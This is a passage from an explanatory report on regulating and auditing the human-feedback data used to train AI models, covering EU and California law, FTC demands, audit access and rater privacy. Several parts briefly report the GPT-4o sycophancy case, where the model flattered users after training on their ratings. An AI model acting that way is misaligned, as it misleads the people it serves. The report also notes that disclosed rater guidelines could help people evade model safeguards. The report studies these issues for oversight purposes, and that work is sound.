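Senate Bill 53, in force since the same day, concerns catastrophic risks from the largest models. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. The bill mentions reinforcement learning only in its rule for counting the computing power that determines which models it covers. It doesn't require developers to disclose training data or raters' work.

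Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

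The main provisions of all three concern dangerous models rather than the feedback used to train them. Still, an evaluator working inside the company could learn things that no published summary contains, such as which vendor delivered last month's labels or why the instructions changed in week three. Whether that would help with auditing human feedback depends on the evaluator's powers. An evaluator with the right to test a model but not to open its training records would have little advantage over an outside tester with early access.

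| Law or proposal | Does it name human feedback? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 10 and Annex IV | No, but both name labelling | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: Annex XI | No; training data in general, and alignment for the most powerful models | Applies |
| EU: code of practice form | Yes, as "human preferences" in an example | In use, but voluntary |
| EU: public summary | No; training data in general, including data for alignment | Applies |
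| EU: Articles 91 and 92 | No; information needed to assess compliance, and access to the model | Apply |
| California: AB 2013 | No; training data in general, including types of labels | Applies |
| California: SB 53 | No; catastrophic risk | Applies |
| Congress: three proposals | Not in their main provisions | Not law |

### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked OpenAI about human feedback well before any of these laws took effect. On 13 July 2023, The Washington Post published a redacted copy of the FTC's civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that comes before any lawsuit. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had handled personal data unfairly or deceptively, and whether its products had harmed people, for example by making false statements about them. Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) counts 49 questions and requests for 17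 classes of documents.

Some of the questions were about raters. The Regulatory Review quotes the demand's request for more information on "reinforcement learning through human feedback". According to Alston & Bird, the FTC also asked about the people involved in training, the role of human feedback and oversight of the process. Mintz lists a request for OpenAI's internal policies on overseeing human reviewers, and LexBlog (2023) says OpenAI had to explain how it fine-tunes and retrains its models.

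Complete answers would have filled in several rows of the access table, including how OpenAI managed its raters and perhaps what it told them. They would have revealed less about the other rows. A policy on overseeing reviewers describes only what was supposed to happen, and a regulator would still have needed the labels to check whether other people would have made the same choices.

The leak made the FTC's questions public, but not OpenAI's answers. The FTC normally keeps such investigations secret, and ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* points out that outsiders seldom know an investigation exists until the agency closes it or takes action. Many end without action. The FTC may publish parts of what it obtains if that serves the public interest, but an auditor can't count on this.

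The demand also met political resistance. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, argued that the FTC had traditionally looked at harm from a product's use, not its design. He compared the demand to regulating how a phone is built in order to enforce the do-not-call registry, and asked why the agency was moving from a model's outputs to its training data. He also objected to the leak, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had.

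Cruz's point limits this route. The FTC's authority comes from consumer protection law, so it needs a plausible link between the labels and some harm to consumers. The 2025 GPT-4o update provided one, because OpenAI itself connected users' ratings to the model's sycophancy. In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena that covers "model sycophancy", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (ABC News, 2026) also reports the subpoena. An investigation into the cause of the sycophancy will lead to the feedback.

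A later FTC order is a better template for an auditor's request. In September 2025 the agency began studying companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* asks companies what data their models are based on and how they "trained, fine-tuned, tested, red-teamed, audited, or analyzed" them. A company official must swear to the answers. If the company lacks some of the information, it must give the FTC the names and addresses of those who have it within 14 days. A similar rule for human feedback would have prevented answers like Writer's, which named no supplier.

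The FTC will report companies' confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form, and it normally gives ten days' notice before disclosing anything a company has marked confidential. This compromise would also work for an audit. For example, the auditor could publish that four of seven companies kept no dated instructions, without naming them.

### Audit practice and independence

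Auditors with a contract don't need a subpoena, but they get only the access the contract provides. For AI models, that has often meant sending prompts and reading the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than this "black-box" access. They distinguish it from "white-box" access, which lets an auditor examine and modify the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as its code, documentation, data and internal test results.

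Records of human feedback are outside-the-box information, so even full access to the model's weights would not include them. Casper and colleagues argue that this kind of information helps auditors choose what to test and find the source of a problem. In the sycophancy case, auditors could not have found the source through prompts alone.

Prompting the model is enough to answer some questions. A regulator that only needs to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can ask it medical questions, without relying on the company's records. The regulator needs those records to check a claim about how the feedback was produced, such as "our safety labels come from trained nurses".

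Two more recent proposals treat auditing as ongoing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) suggests that an outside party check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The review would cover human feedback only if the framework makes a commitment about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for deep access to private information and defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

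For preference data, an audit near the bottom of that scale could re-label one random sample and read the accompanying instructions. Near the top, the auditor would receive a fingerprint of each batch on the day the vendor delivered it, insert its own anchor items and choose raters to interview. A company could clean up a single file before an announced visit much more easily than it could maintain a false set of weekly deliveries for a year.

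Auditors also need a standard to judge the records against. The German engineering association VDE connects the AI Act's rules on labelling to three international standards: ISO/IEC 5259 on data quality, ISO/IEC 8183 on the life cycle of data and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. Part 4 of ISO/IEC 5259 is the most relevant because it gives guidance on labelling training data and also covers reinforcement learning. These standards are about having a sound process, so an organisation could follow a good labelling procedure, pass an inspection and still have raters who disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did. A procedure can't give raters a shared standard if they don't already have one.

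The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the people who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories then polluted less.

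Label quality is harder to measure than smoke, so an auditor who wants to please a client can do so more easily. An auditor who finds 25% disagreement may be able to defend calling it either normal for subjective work or a serious fault. The Gujarat rules would be fairly easy to apply to label audits. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign the auditor, and a second auditor could re-label some of the same pairs.

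The new raters must also be independent. If Scale AI managed the original raters, an auditor who hires it for the repeat will get the same screening and training, and possibly some of the same people. The auditor and developer should also agree on publication terms before the work begins. A sensible contract would let the developer correct factual errors and request redactions, but not block the report. It would also require the auditor to list every record it asked for and didn't get.

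### Objections to opening the records

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could benefit from seeing a rubric that took months to refine, the weight given to each kind of label, or the answers of an unreleased model. But an auditor can usually report a result without revealing any of these, for example by stating that new raters disagreed with 25% of 800 labels.

Secure rooms are a tested way to let people analyse material that they may not take away. Britain's Office for National Statistics lets accredited researchers work with confidential records on its own system, and staff check the results before they leave it. A developer could give an auditor the same kind of access, although someone else should run the system so that the developer can't watch which records the auditor opens. Re-labelling need not show any one rater much of the data, since 40 raters could judge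 20 pairs each from a set of 100,000.

Disclosing rater instructions could also help people evade a model's safeguards. Guidelines on weapons or self-harm may show exactly where the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers falls, and someone could use them to write a request that stays just within it. This risk justifies redacting worked examples from public versions, but it is a weak reason to withhold the full text from a vetted auditor, since a large project's raters have already read it and some have passed such documents to journalists. The general order of priorities is less sensitive, and OpenAI already publishes its rules for model behaviour.

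Raters' privacy deserves more weight because raters have the least say in the matter. Replacing their names with random numbers doesn't always protect it. The 6,400 raters in NVIDIA's project came from 77 countries and regions, an average of about 83 each. Dividing each of those groups by five age bands, two genders and four fields of study leaves about two people per subgroup. Anyone who knew a rater's background could probably pick out that person's labels.

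The vendor can keep the list that links rater numbers to names and give the auditor only broad categories, such as a continent instead of a country. For questions about raters' backgrounds, the vendor can run the auditor's code itself and return totals, leaving out any group smaller than, say, ten people. Each rater's number has to stay the same throughout the project, or the auditor can't measure drift. Keeping the numbers fixed makes the file more revealing, and such data can still count as personal data under EU law, so the auditor should delete it when the work is finished.

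Confidentiality agreements can prevent an auditor from talking to raters. Raters may lose their jobs for describing the work, and may not know whether the agreement allows them to speak to an auditor. The developer and vendor can partly solve this by promising in writing that raters may speak to the auditor and show their instructions. The auditor should then choose interviewees at random from the list of numbers and contact them without going through a manager, because a vendor would tend to pick satisfied raters.

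The law protects some people who report problems without permission. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out nearly all raters, particularly those who work for a vendor. EU whistleblower rules are broader. They apply to breaches of the AI Act and cover people who work for contractors and subcontractors. However, they protect only reports of legal breaches, and giving raters contradictory instructions may not break the law. A rater outside the EU may also find the protection hard to enforce against a local employer.

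Cost is the least convincing objection for most entries in the table. Re-labelling 800 pairs would cost about $800 with ordinary raters, or about $21,000 with lawyers paid the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered them. The higher figure is only about 4% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a small labelling contract. If nobody kept the records in order, finding them may cost more than re-labelling them. A developer can avoid most of this expense by saving dates, versions and rater numbers from the start.

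Auditing training records is expensive because it involves inspecting or repeating a large training run. An auditor with a limited budget can first ask for the filters and weights applied to the feedback data. These are small files that a developer can copy in minutes, and they would reveal a choice like counting every chat pair four times.
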